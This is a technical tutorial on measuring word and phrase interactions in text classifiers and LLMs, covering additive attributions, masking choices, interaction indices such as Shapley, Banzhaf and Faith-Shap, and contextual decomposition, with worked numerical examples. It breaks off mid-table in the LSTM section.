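# Recovering token and phrase interactions in text classifiers and large language models

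## Why scores for single words miss phrases

A text classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. It gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Given some text, a large language model (LLM) assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and running again. Both kinds of model perform millions or billions of arithmetic operations to get from the words to the result, and nobody can tell just by looking at those operations which words made the difference.

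Feature attribution tries to measure how much each part of a single text contributed to a number f, computed from the model's output. For a classifier, f is usually the logit of one class. For an LLM, a common choice is to take the model's answer to the full prompt and measure how probable that answer remains when part of the prompt is hidden. The most widely used methods give one score per word. This works well when words act separately, but not for a phrase like "never fails", which is praise although neither word is praise by itself.

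### What an additive attribution is

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that six existing explanation methods shared one form, which they named additive feature attribution. The explanation is itself a small model:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

The variable zᵢ is 1 if word i stays in the text and 0 if it is hidden, φᵢ is the score of word i, and φ₀ is a baseline. The predicted value of f for any partly hidden version of the text is φ₀ plus the scores of the words that remain.

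LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods of this form, compute their scores differently. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which hides random selections of words, runs the classifier on each altered text, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The regression gives more weight to texts closer to the original, and the user limits how many words can receive a score. Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, builds on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It scores each word by the average change in f when that word is added, over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time to an empty text.

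These scores can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have no bearing on religion. A list of single words was the right explanation there because each word indicated the class by itself.

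Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP gives the only additive explanation with three desirable properties: the scores add up to the model's actual output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution rises or stays the same in every context. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes explicit that this theorem takes the additive form and the choice of f as given. The theorem therefore singles out one additive explanation but provides no reason to think that any additive explanation fits the model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in LIME, warning that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the text in question, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

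### Never, fails, and never fails

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example. A sentiment classifier rates the sentence positive, but rates it negative when "never" is hidden. Kang and colleagues found that standard additive methods gave "never" and "fails" each a positive score, as if both were words of praise.

Some invented numbers make it clear how that happens. Suppose f is the logit for "positive", and keep the other four words in place throughout:

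| Which of the two words stay | Text | f |
|---|---|---|
| both | Her acting never fails to impress | 3 |
| "never" only | Her acting never ___ to impress | −1 |
| "fails" only | Her acting ___ fails to impress | −2 |
| neither | Her acting ___ ___ to impress | 1 |

Adding only "never" to the bare text lowers f by 2, and adding only "fails" lowers it by 3. If the words acted separately, the full sentence would score 1 − 2 − 3 = −4, but it scores 3.

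The Shapley value of "never" is 1.5, the average of its effect on f when it is added first (−2) and when it is added second (+5). For "fails", the effects are −3 and +4, so its value is 0.5. Both values are positive, as in the real example, and they add up to the right total (1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3). But for "Her acting ___ fails to impress", the same explanation predicts 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while the model gives −2.

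The scores fail because the pair has an effect of its own, which the additive form can only assign to the two words. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) shows the general pattern in a game whose value is 1 when every member of a given group is present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value divides that 1 equally among the members, so in a group of two each gets one half. Two players who each contribute one half on their own would get the same scores, so a reader cannot tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

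### The interaction of two words

The effect that belongs to the pair can be isolated with four values of f:

I = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

In the example this is 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 1 = 7, the distance between the −4 that separate effects would have produced and the 3 that the model produced. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) builds its measure from this difference and explains why this choice is natural. If two features do not interact, adding the second has the same influence whether or not the first is there, so the four terms cancel.

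The four values of an additive explanation always have an interaction of 0, whatever its word scores. If the model's four values have an interaction of 7, the explanation must therefore be off by at least 7/4 = 1.75 on at least one of the four texts. An ordinary least-squares fit is off by exactly 1.75 on all of them. LIME's weighting can only move the error towards texts with less weight, and SHAP puts all of it on the two texts with one word missing.

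A small game from Gevaert and Saeys includes a pair of players that doesn't interact and a pair that does. Players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 4 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 3, the sum of what they earn alone, so their interaction is zero. Players 2 and 3 together earn 7, one more than their sum, so their interaction is 1. In this game, the interaction between players 2 and 3 stays the same if player 1 joins. In real text, the interaction between two words often changes depending on which other words are present. Groups of three or more words can also have effects that none of their pairs account for, and measuring those effects requires a longer formula.

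### Synergy and redundancy

Two units are synergistic when their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and redundant when it is smaller, typically because they carry overlapping information. Kang and colleagues show both in a model that described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. The image patches showing the dog had positive interactions with those showing the ball, which indicates synergy. Patches showing different parts of the dog had negative interactions with each other, which indicates redundancy, since each part added less to the description when the others were present.

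When both units push f upwards, a positive I means synergy and a negative I means redundancy. When both push it downwards, the signs swap, because an overlap between two negative effects makes the total less negative. *Faith-Shap* (2022), a paper about one particular interaction score, gives an example from a review of a rented film, with scores of −0.321 for "instead", −0.205 for "headache" and +0.252 for the pair. These sum to −0.274, close to the score for "instead" alone, so the positive pair score reflects two complaints that mostly repeat each other. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of house prices, where most of the influential pairs were substitutes. For houses with a below-average predicted price, the single-feature effects were negative and the pair effects positive.

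"Never fails" also has negative separate effects and a positive interaction, but its words are not redundant. Two fully redundant words with effects of −2 and −3 would have a joint effect of −3, so their interaction would be 2. An interaction of 7 outweighs both separate effects and makes the joint effect positive. Readers therefore need the single-word scores as well as the interaction score to tell what kind of combination they are looking at.

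Dhamdhere and colleagues measured interactions between words in a sentiment classifier, using their index on a hundred movie-review examples and expressing each interaction as a fraction of the total change in output. The largest value they printed was 0.778, for negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed". In a phrase calling something "both inspiring and pure joy", the word "both" amplified "inspiring" by 0.1. A less expected interaction was between "A" and "crisp", which scored 0.48 in a review that opened with those words. "A" had almost no effect alone, and they think the classifier gives "crisp" extra weight at the start of a review. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each type is. Still, the last one is a good reason to measure interactions rather than assume them from grammar, since the rules of grammar wouldn't predict it.

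### Too many groups to try

For a short sentence, it is practical to apply the formula to every pair of words. Twenty words contain 190 pairs, but the four-term differences share most of their terms. The full text is used for every pair, and a text with one word hidden is used for every pair that includes that word. With all other words kept, covering every pair takes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 runs of the model.

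A 500-word review contains 124,750 pairs of words and 20,708,500 triples. At a hundred model runs per second, with one run per group, the pairs would take about 21 minutes and the triples another 2.4 days. The 500 words have 2⁵⁰⁰ possible subsets, a number with 151 digits.

The number of groups of up to d words in a text of n words grows roughly as nᵈ, and Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of methods that list every group at around 20 inputs. To handle longer texts, a method has to assume that only a few of the possible groups matter and find them without checking the rest.

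### Two ways in

One way to score a phrase is to trace its contribution through the network. Every step of the computation is known arithmetic, so each internal value can be split into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves anything else. At the output, the first part is the phrase's score. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) calls this method contextual decomposition. In the restaurant-review phrase "used to be my favorite", it gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one, while the older methods tested in the paper rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. The method has the advantage that the model only processes the original text, but it requires access to the weights and a new set of splitting rules for each type of network. The rules are also partly conventional, because there is no uniquely correct way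 to divide the output of a non-linear function among its inputs.

The other way is to treat the model as a black box, mask parts of the input, and see how f changes. LIME and SHAP already do this, but capturing interactions requires fitting the results with a function that has terms for groups of words as well as single words. Masking requires only a numerical output from the model, so Kang and colleagues could apply it to GPT-4o mini, whose weights are unpublished. However, each mask requires a full run of the model. Masking also produces unnatural text, such as "Her acting ___ ___ to impress", and the model may be reacting partly to the gaps themselves as well as to the missing words.

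### From short reviews to long prompts

Murdoch and colleagues worked with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a standard tool for language in 2018. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and carries a running state from each word to the next. They used short texts. The movie reviews had 2 to 52 words, and they kept only Yelp reviews of at most 40 words to save computation.

Over the next few years, much of the work went into masking and deciding how to score a group. Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed their index in 2019. The number of runs needed to compute it exactly doubles with every added word, so for text they first picked a handful of influential words with a single-word method and looked for interactions only among those. This filter would miss a pair of words that each look unimportant alone. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) looked for larger groups by detecting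 interacting pairs and merging the ones that overlap. *Faith-Shap* (2022) also gives a score to every group up to a chosen size, so the numbers again grow rapidly.

In 2025, SPEX greatly increased the length of text that could be analyzed, to around 1,000 inputs. It chooses its masks so that a few strong interactions can be decoded from the results, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy line. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a text of 100 units. Their own method produces equally accurate explanations with roughly a tenth as many. By April 2026, when Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) published an overview of both methods in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, the code for each was part of SHAP-IQ, a public software library for computing interaction scores.

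## Defining the measurement: units, masks, output score and interaction formula

To measure an interaction, an analyst must choose which pieces of the text to hide, what to put in their place, which number to read from the model, and how to combine those numbers into a score. None of these choices has a single right answer, and the same model and sentence can yield a large interaction under one set of choices and none under another.

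One small table illustrates all four. It uses "Her acting never fails to impress" again, but now three words can each be kept or masked: "never" (N), "fails" (F) and "impress" (I). This gives 2³ = 8 masked texts, all of which keep "Her", "acting" and "to". The values of f, the logit for "positive", are invented and separate from those in the earlier two-word table.

| Words that stay | none | N | F | I | NF | NI | FI | NFI |
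|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 3 |

"Impress" alone scores 2. Adding either "never" or "fails" lowers the score to −2, and adding both raises it to 3. S is the set of units kept in the text, and f(S) is the model's score with all other units hidden.

### Units

A unit is whatever the mask keeps or hides as a whole. Using each model's own tokens as units makes it hard to compare models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares language models from three families and uses words instead, because GPT-2 splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s" while LLaMA-7B keeps it whole. Tokens also produce uninformative interactions. Two halves of a rare word usually interact strongly because neither half means much alone.

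Grouping tokens into a larger unit hides the interactions between them. Suppose "never fails" is one unit in the table above. Only four masked texts remain, with scores of 0 for neither unit, 1 for "never fails", 2 for "impress" and 3 for both. The interaction between the two units is 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0. The strongest interaction in the sentence, between "never" and "fails", is now part of the phrase's own score. The result correctly shows that the phrase doesn't interact with "impress", but it's useless to someone looking for negation.

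The right unit size depends on what the model has to combine. Kang and colleagues used words for film reviews and for DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. They used sentences for HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from several Wikipedia articles. A sentence usually carries a whole fact, so an interaction between two sentences suggests that the model needed both facts together. If the units are words, hiding one word of a fact often leaves enough context for the model to infer it, so the fact's effect is spread thinly over many words and interactions. Using words also makes n far larger.

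Not everything in a prompt has to be a unit. Wang and colleagues masked words only in the user's instruction and kept the system prompt fixed. They also limited themselves to 13 words per instruction, because their method ran the model on every possible mask, and 13 words already give 2¹³ = 8,192 masks. To choose the 13, they left out punctuation and the "stop words" listed in NLTK, a standard language-processing library. That list includes "not" and "no", so an analysis that follows this rule can't find the interaction in "not good", because it never masks "not".

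### What to put in place of a hidden unit

The simplest option is to delete the word and close the gap, but this can leave an ungrammatical sentence. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This movie is great" becoming "This movie great". Deletion also shifts every later token to a new position. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids the shift by leaving the token in place and hiding it with the attention mask, the setting that controls which tokens the model can draw on at each step. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models such as GPT-4o mini don't have.

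Most work on interactions replaces removed tokens with a placeholder. BERT-type models have a special mask token and learn language by predicting the words hidden behind it, so the token represents missing text for them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) relies on the same property in a diffusion language model, which trains by filling in masked tokens throughout a text, making the mask token "a learned representation" of missing information. Most LLMs, however, are autoregressive, meaning they train by predicting the next token from the ones before it. According to the same paper, such models have no trained state for absence and never learned to treat an all-zero vector or a padding token as missing information.

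Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Wang and colleagues write that replacing a word with a mask token removes its meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts", meaning side effects from inputs unlike the training data. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) makes the same claim in the same words. But Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA, which are autoregressive and were not trained to treat any particular token as an absence. The claim is plausible for BERT but needs evidence for these models.

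Kang and colleagues describe their method with a mask token, but they ran their text experiments with the unknown-word token, which older vocabularies needed for any word they didn't contain. This token differs slightly from a mask because it marks a word that is present but unidentified. DistilBERT, their film-review classifier, has such a token in its vocabulary. Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4o mini can represent any string with smaller pieces, so the placeholder is probably just an odd string in their prompts.

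Resampling fills the gap with plausible words instead of a placeholder. A language model proposes the words, the analyst runs the model under study on each completed text, and f(S) is the average output. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, ReAgent, which replaces each token of the context with likely alternatives and records the change in the output. The text stays fluent, but the baseline becomes the word's likely substitutes. In "Her acting ___ fails to impress", the score of "never" compares it with words that might include "rarely" and "often". If the language model mostly proposes "never" again, the word will seem unimportant only because it was easy to guess. Each mask also takes several runs. Some phrase scores in the next section resample the words around the phrase instead.

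### When the model has never met such a text

Training determines a model's behaviour on ordinary text. The model also returns a number for a masked input such as "Her acting ___ ___ to ___", although training doesn't define what f should be there.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) showed that models can make confident predictions from text that makes little sense to people. Its method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word from a text as long as the model's prediction stays the same. People were less accurate on the reduced texts than on the originals. One test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Fifty reduced examples per class, made with one model, triggered the same prediction in a different model 81.3% of the time. The paper attributes these results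 to overconfidence and oversensitivity to small changes in the input. A high f(S) in an interaction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the words in S still carry the meaning that produced the original prediction.

One response was to train the model further on masked inputs so that they are no longer out of distribution. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, discussed below, lists *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) among the works that do this. The method can work well, but the explanation then describes the retrained model, and outsiders cannot retrain a closed model.

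Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) measure the distortion directly in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They use a definition from earlier research on images, which compares how often the model predicts each class on complete inputs and on randomly masked ones. The difference is expressed as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If masking only removed information at random, it should not favour one class systematically. In one example, an image classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, then switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. In their language tests, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct medical exam questions with up to 90% of the words replaced by the string UNKWORDS. In their experience, the bias depends strongly on the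 fraction of the input that is missing.

That dependence matters more for interactions than for single-word scores. Suppose each placeholder lowers f by 0.5. In the four-term formula for a pair, f drops by 0.5 for each text with one word missing and by 1 for the text with both missing, so the drops cancel. Now suppose that one placeholder lowers f by 0.5 but two lower it by 2, because the model can handle one gap but not two. The formula then gives 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1, which would be added to the real interaction of every pair of words in the text, even unrelated pairs.

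Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which takes little computation and leaves the model unchanged. It applies a linear correction, Wz + b, to the model's logits z, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs agree with those on the complete inputs. The fit has no bad local solutions, and in their experiments it reduced the bias about as well as, or better than, methods that need more computation. They recommend a separate correction for each masking rate. Measuring interactions is another reason to do this, because the constant b in a single correction cancels from every interaction formula and so can't remove a spurious −1 of the kind just described. With either approach, MCal is fitted as if the prediction on the complete text were also right for the masked text, but removing "never" from "never fails" should change the prediction.

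### The output score

With a classifier, f is usually a logit, and using a probability instead can create an interaction that the logits don't have. For example, suppose two words each add 2 to the log-odds of "positive", the logarithm of p/(1 − p), whether or not the other word is present. If the log-odds are 0 with neither word, they are 2 with either word alone and 4 with both, so the interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, which give an interaction of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The words look redundant only because a probability can't go above 1.

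A single logit can change without affecting the prediction, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 3 to every logit raises f by 3 but leaves the prediction the same. Using a logit difference as f removes this problem. For a true-or-false puzzle given to GPT-4o mini, Kang and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". With more than two classes, one option is to subtract the highest logit among the wrong classes, as Butler and colleagues did for an image classifier. The wrong class with the highest logit may then change from one mask to the next, and each change puts a kink in f that can register as an interaction.

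For a written answer, f measures how probable the model's original answer remains under each mask. The answer consists of many tokens, y₁, …, y_L, so the standard score averages their log-probabilities:

f(S) = (1/L) · [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(y_L)]

The score f is the average log-probability of the answer tokens, where each probability is conditional on the masked prompt and the answer tokens before it. This average equals the negative log-perplexity of the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, then f = (log 0.8 + log 0.5)/2 = −0.46, and the perplexity is e^0.46 = 1.58. Papers in this area variously describe the score as perplexity, log-perplexity and negative log-perplexity, and reversing the sign of f reverses the sign of every interaction.

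Wang and colleagues convert the same average to log-odds. They take the geometric mean p̄ of the token probabilities, 0.63 in the example, and define f = log(p̄/(1 − p̄)) = 0.54. They score the dataset's reference answer rather than the model's own, so their analysis explains what moves the model towards the correct answer rather than why it answered as it did.

Any score based on a fixed answer measures only one wording. If the model gives the same answer to a masked prompt in different words, f falls just as it would if the answer had changed. Kang and colleagues mention alternatives that compare the meanings of the new and original outputs, for example by measuring the similarity of their text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. These alternatives require the model to generate a new answer for every mask and a second model to compare it with the original.

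### AND and OR interactions

With units, mask and score settled, f is just a table of 2ⁿ numbers, and each interaction formula is a way to summarize it. The most basic is the AND interaction, also called a Möbius coefficient or Harsanyi dividend:

AND(T) = Σ (−1)^(t − s) f(S), summed over all subsets S of T

Here t and s are the numbers of units in T and S. For a single word, the formula gives the effect of adding it to an otherwise empty set. For a pair, it is the four-term difference with every other unit hidden: AND(NF) = 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4. For the triple, it takes the full text, subtracts the pairs, adds back the single words and subtracts the empty text:

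AND(NFI) = 3 − (1 − 2 − 2) + (−1 − 2 + 2) − 0 = 5

The three words together produce 5 more than all their smaller combinations account for.

The score of any masked text exactly equals f(none) plus the AND interactions of every group fully present in it. The full text contains every group, so its score is −1 − 2 + 2 + 4 − 3 − 2 + 5 = 3. Wang and colleagues prove this "universal matching property" and conclude that the interactions represent the model's inference patterns. The proof is sound, but the property holds for any table of 2ⁿ numbers, including random ones, because the formula describes 2ⁿ values with 2ⁿ coefficients. Only the pattern of the coefficients can provide evidence about the model. If a handful are large and the rest are close to zero, the table has a structure that random numbers would lack.

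An OR interaction is an effect that appears when at least one unit of the group is present, so it suits redundant units. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and f rises by 2 whether one or both words are present. Describing this takes three AND interactions (2 for each word and −2 for the pair) but only one OR interaction, OR(pair) = 2. OR interactions can be computed by swapping kept and hidden units throughout the table, applying the AND formula, and changing the sign.

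The OR interaction of "never" and "fails" is −9, the negative of the four-term difference with "impress" kept: 3 − (−2) − (−2) + 2 = 9. So AND measures a pair with all other units hidden, while OR measures it with them in place. In a prompt of 100 units, the AND interaction of a pair depends on texts with at least 98 units missing, where the model's output is least reliable, while the OR interaction depends on texts with at most two missing.

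### Fourier coefficients and Banzhaf interactions

The Fourier transform describes the same table with parity patterns. The pattern for a group T is +1 when an even number of its units stay and −1 when an odd number stay. The Fourier coefficient is the average of f multiplied by that pattern:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^(number of units in both S and T) f(S), summed over all S

For "never" and "fails", the pattern is +1 on the four texts that keep both words or neither, whose scores sum to 0 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. It is −1 on the four that keep only one, whose scores sum to −1 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −7. The coefficient is (6 + 7)/8 = 1.625, by far the largest of the eight, because the scores are mostly positive in the first group and all negative in the second.

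A word that raises f has a negative coefficient of its own, because its pattern is −1 when the word stays. At one point, Kang and colleagues let S stand for the hidden units, which reverses the sign of every coefficient for a group with an odd number of units.

A Banzhaf interaction is easier to interpret. It takes the interaction of T in every possible context and averages the results with equal weight. "Never" and "fails" have two contexts here, without "impress" (4) and with it (9), so their Banzhaf interaction is 6.5. The Fourier coefficient contains the same information on a different scale:

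Banzhaf(T) = (−2)^t F(T)

For the pair "never" and "fails", that is 4 × 1.625 = 6.5. The conversion table in the appendix of Butler and colleagues gives −2F(T) instead. This appears to be a misprint, since the table cites Kang and colleagues for the derivation and their result is (−2)^t F(T). The two formulas agree only for single units. For this pair, the printed version would give −3.25, which is half the size and has the wrong sign.

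| Group | f | AND | OR | Fourier | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| N | −1 | −1 | 5 | −0.375 | 0.75 |
| F | −2 | −2 | 5 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| I | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.375 | 0.75 |
| NF | 1 | 4 | −9 | 1.625 | 6.5 |
| NI | −2 | −3 | −2 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| FI | −2 | −2 | −3 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| NFI | 3 | 5 | 5 | −0.625 | 5 |

Fourier coefficients have a practical advantage when f is erratic. The AND interaction of five units adds and subtracts 32 values of f. If each value has an independent error of typical size σ, the result has an error of about 5.7σ. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the masks, so the errors mostly cancel. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate Fourier coefficients first, then compute AND interactions from them.

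### The Shapley family

The Shapley value gives each word an equal share of every AND interaction it belongs to. "Never" gets −1 + 4/2 − 3/2 + 5/3 = 1.17, "fails" gets 0.67 and "impress" gets 1.17. These add up to 3. All three are positive, so the negation is hidden, as in the two-word example.

Another single-word score, influence, measures how much the output changes when a word is added or removed, regardless of direction. Butler and colleagues include it in their list of conversions as the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of all groups containing the word. "Never" scores 3.19, "fails" 3.06 and "impress" only 0.56, so influence does identify the two words that matter most, but it doesn't show what they do together.

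The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value to groups. Like the Banzhaf interaction, it averages the interaction of T over contexts, but it gives every context size the same total weight. With three words, a pair has one context of each size, so both indices give 6.5 for "never" and "fails". They can differ in longer texts. For a pair in a 100-unit prompt, more than 99% of the possible contexts keep between 34 and 64 of the other 98 units. The Banzhaf interaction therefore mostly reflects texts that are roughly half hidden, while the Shapley interaction index gives each context size equal weight, including those that leave the text nearly empty or nearly complete.

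The differences are clearest when every score is written in terms of AND interactions. In the table below, R ranges over T and all larger groups that contain it, and r is the number of units in R. Kang and colleagues derived the Fourier versions, except the one for OR, which comes from Butler and colleagues.

| Score of T | From AND interactions | From Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND(T) | (−2)^t Σ F(R) |
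| OR | −(−1)^t Σ AND(R) | −(−2)^t Σ (−1)^r F(R) |
| Banzhaf | Σ AND(R) / 2^(r − t) | (−2)^t F(T) |
| Shapley interaction | Σ AND(R) / (r − t + 1) | (−2)^t Σ F(R) / (r − t + 1), only where r − t is even |

Of these scores, only AND and OR add up to the model's output. The three Shapley values already account for the whole change of 3, so any scores for pairs are additional to it. Dividing the output among words and phrases requires an index that limits group size to d and whose scores for all groups up to that size add up to f(full text) − f(none).

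*Faith-Shap* explains why there is more than one such index. The Shapley value is the only single-word score that meets a certain set of requirements, such as adding up to the output, but many scores for groups of two or more words meet them, so each index needs a further rule.

The Shapley-Taylor index of Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal keeps the AND interactions of all groups smaller than d and divides each larger AND interaction equally among the groups of size d inside it. With d = 2, the triple's 5 is split equally among the three pairs, so the pair "never" and "fails" gets 4 + 5/3 = 5.67. *Faith-Shap* criticizes the rule for favouring the largest groups it scores at the expense of the smaller ones. In the example, the single words get nothing from the triple, and their scores describe only each word's effect with the other two hidden.

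Faith-Shap chooses the scores that predict f best. It looks for the function with terms for groups of up to d units that comes closest to f over all masks. The fit must be exact for the full and the empty text, and it gives more weight to masks that hide very few or very many units. The solution has a closed form:

FaithShap(T) = AND(T) + (−1)^(d − t) · t/(d + t) · C(d, t) · Σ [C(r − 1, d) / C(r + d − 1, d + t)] · AND(R)

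The sum covers only groups R that contain T and have more than d units, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a. With d = 2, the triple adds 2.5 to each pair and subtracts 0.83 from each word.

| | Shapley value | Shapley-Taylor, d = 2 | Faith-Shap, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1.17 | −1 | −1.83 |
| F | 0.67 | −2 | −2.83 |
| I | 1.17 | 2 | 1.17 |
| NF | | 5.67 | 6.5 |
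| NI | | −1.33 | −0.5 |
| FI | | −0.33 | 0.5 |

Each column adds up to 3, apart from rounding. Both pairwise indices recover the negation, with negative values for two words and a large positive value for their pair. The pair "fails" and "impress" is slightly redundant in one column and slightly synergistic in the other. Neither sign is wrong, because the interaction of those two words is −2 without "never" and +3 with it, and any single number for the pair combines both values. When an interaction is small and its sign depends on the index, it's safer to report its value in each context.

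### Surrogates and R²

An explanation with only a few interactions can't reproduce the whole table, so it needs a measure of how close it comes. A surrogate, written f̂, is a simple function that predicts the model's output on masked versions of one text. It might be a sum of word scores, or a sum of a few dozen parity patterns. Its faithfulness is the share of the variation in f that it predicts:

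R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²

Both sums run over all masks, and f̄ is the average of f. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always predicts f̄ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Long texts have too many masks to run them all, so researchers estimate R² on random masks held out from fitting the surrogate. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 per text, and Butler and colleagues used 1,000.

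R² is easy to calculate from the Fourier coefficients in the three-word example, because the variance of f is the sum of their squares, excluding the empty group's coefficient. That variance is 3.36.

| Surrogate | R² |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, added up | −0.74 |
| Best-fitting sum of single-word effects | 0.09 |
| Average plus the parity pattern for "never" and "fails" | 0.79 |
| Best fit with all words and pairs | 0.88 |
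| All eight coefficients | 1 |

One well-chosen interaction predicts far more than the three words do separately. A function is sparse in this sense when most of its coefficients contribute so little that a surrogate can leave them out.

Shapley values can also have a negative R² on real text. Kang and colleagues measured an average R² for SHAP of 0.62 on film reviews of 8 to 15 words and −17.31 on reviews of more than 1,000 words. They don't find this surprising, since Shapley values have to add up to the output for the full text but aren't guaranteed to predict the output for any other mask. LIME, which fits its scores to masked texts, reached 0.59 on the same long reviews.

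R² also depends on the masks used to compute it. Uniformly random masks of a long text hide about half the units, so a high R² means that the surrogate predicts the model's output well when about half the text is missing. Showing that the surrogate has found what drives the output on the original text requires separate tests.

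## Scoring a phrase from inside the network: contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition (CD) traces a phrase's contribution through the network's calculations instead of masking text. Murdoch and colleagues designed CD for LSTMs because these networks multiply internal values, and a product is a natural place to look for interactions between words.

### Splitting the state of an LSTM

The running state of an LSTM consists of two lists of numbers. The cell state c serves as its memory. The hidden state h feeds the next step and, after the last word, the classifier. CD writes each of them as a sum:

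h = β + γ, and c = β_c + γ_c

The β parts hold what the phrase contributes on its own, and the γ parts hold the rest, including effects that depend on words both inside and outside the phrase. After the last word, the classifier multiplies h by a weight matrix W to get its logits. This step is linear, so the logits are Wβ + Wγ, and Wβ is the phrase's score.

The steps before that are not linear. At each word, the LSTM computes:

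new c = forget × old c + input × candidate

new h = output × tanh(new c)

The forget, input and output gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much gets through. The candidate, between −1 and 1, is what the current step would add to the memory if the input gate were fully open. Each gate is the sigmoid of a sum, and the candidate is the tanh of a sum. Each sum has four terms: one from the current word, one from each of the two parts of the old h, and a constant called the bias.

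CD first divides each gate, and the candidate, among these four terms. The sigmoid and tanh are curves, so the effect of a term depends on which others are already in the sum. CD averages the effect of each term over the possible orders of adding them, as the Shapley value does with words. For two terms, the share of y₁ is

½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

Murdoch and colleagues always add the bias first, which leaves six orders for the other three terms.

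CD next multiplies the input gate by the candidate. Each is now a sum of four terms, so the product expands into sixteen smaller products. When the current word belongs to the phrase, eight of these go to β. Four of them involve only the phrase, and four multiply a phrase term by a bias. The other eight go to γ, seven because they have a factor from outside the phrase, plus bias × bias. When the current word lies outside the phrase, every product that involves it goes to γ. CD sorts forget × old c in the same way, then splits tanh(new c) with the two-term formula. It multiplies both parts by the output gate, which it does not split.

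### A cell that reads "not good"

Take an LSTM with a single unit and these invented settings:

- "Not" has left a cell state of −0.5.
- The forget gate is always 0.9 and the output gate always 0.8.
- At "good", the sum inside the input gate gets −2 from "not" (by way of h) and +1 from the bias. The gate is therefore sigmoid(−1) = 0.269. Without "not" it would be sigmoid(1) = 0.731.
- The candidate is tanh(2) = 0.964 and comes entirely from "good".
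- The logit for "positive" is 5 × h.

The new cell state is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.269 × 0.964 = −0.191, and the logit is 5 × 0.8 × tanh(−0.191) = −0.75. "Not" makes the logit negative partly by closing the input gate, which reduces what "good" adds to the cell state.

When "good" is scored alone, the bias opens the gate to 0.731, and "not" then changes it by −0.462. (The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the shares add up to the gate only if one of them includes that 0.5. Here it is included in the bias's share.) Multiplying each share by the candidate gives 0.731 × 0.964 = 0.705, which goes to the phrase, and −0.462 × 0.964 = −0.445, which goes to the remainder because it depends on both words. The remainder also includes the −0.45 left over from the old cell state, for a total of −0.895. Under the two-term formula, the phrase contributes 0.567 to the final tanh, so "good" scores 4 × 0.567 = 2.27.

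| Phrase | Its part of c | Remainder | Its part of tanh(c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
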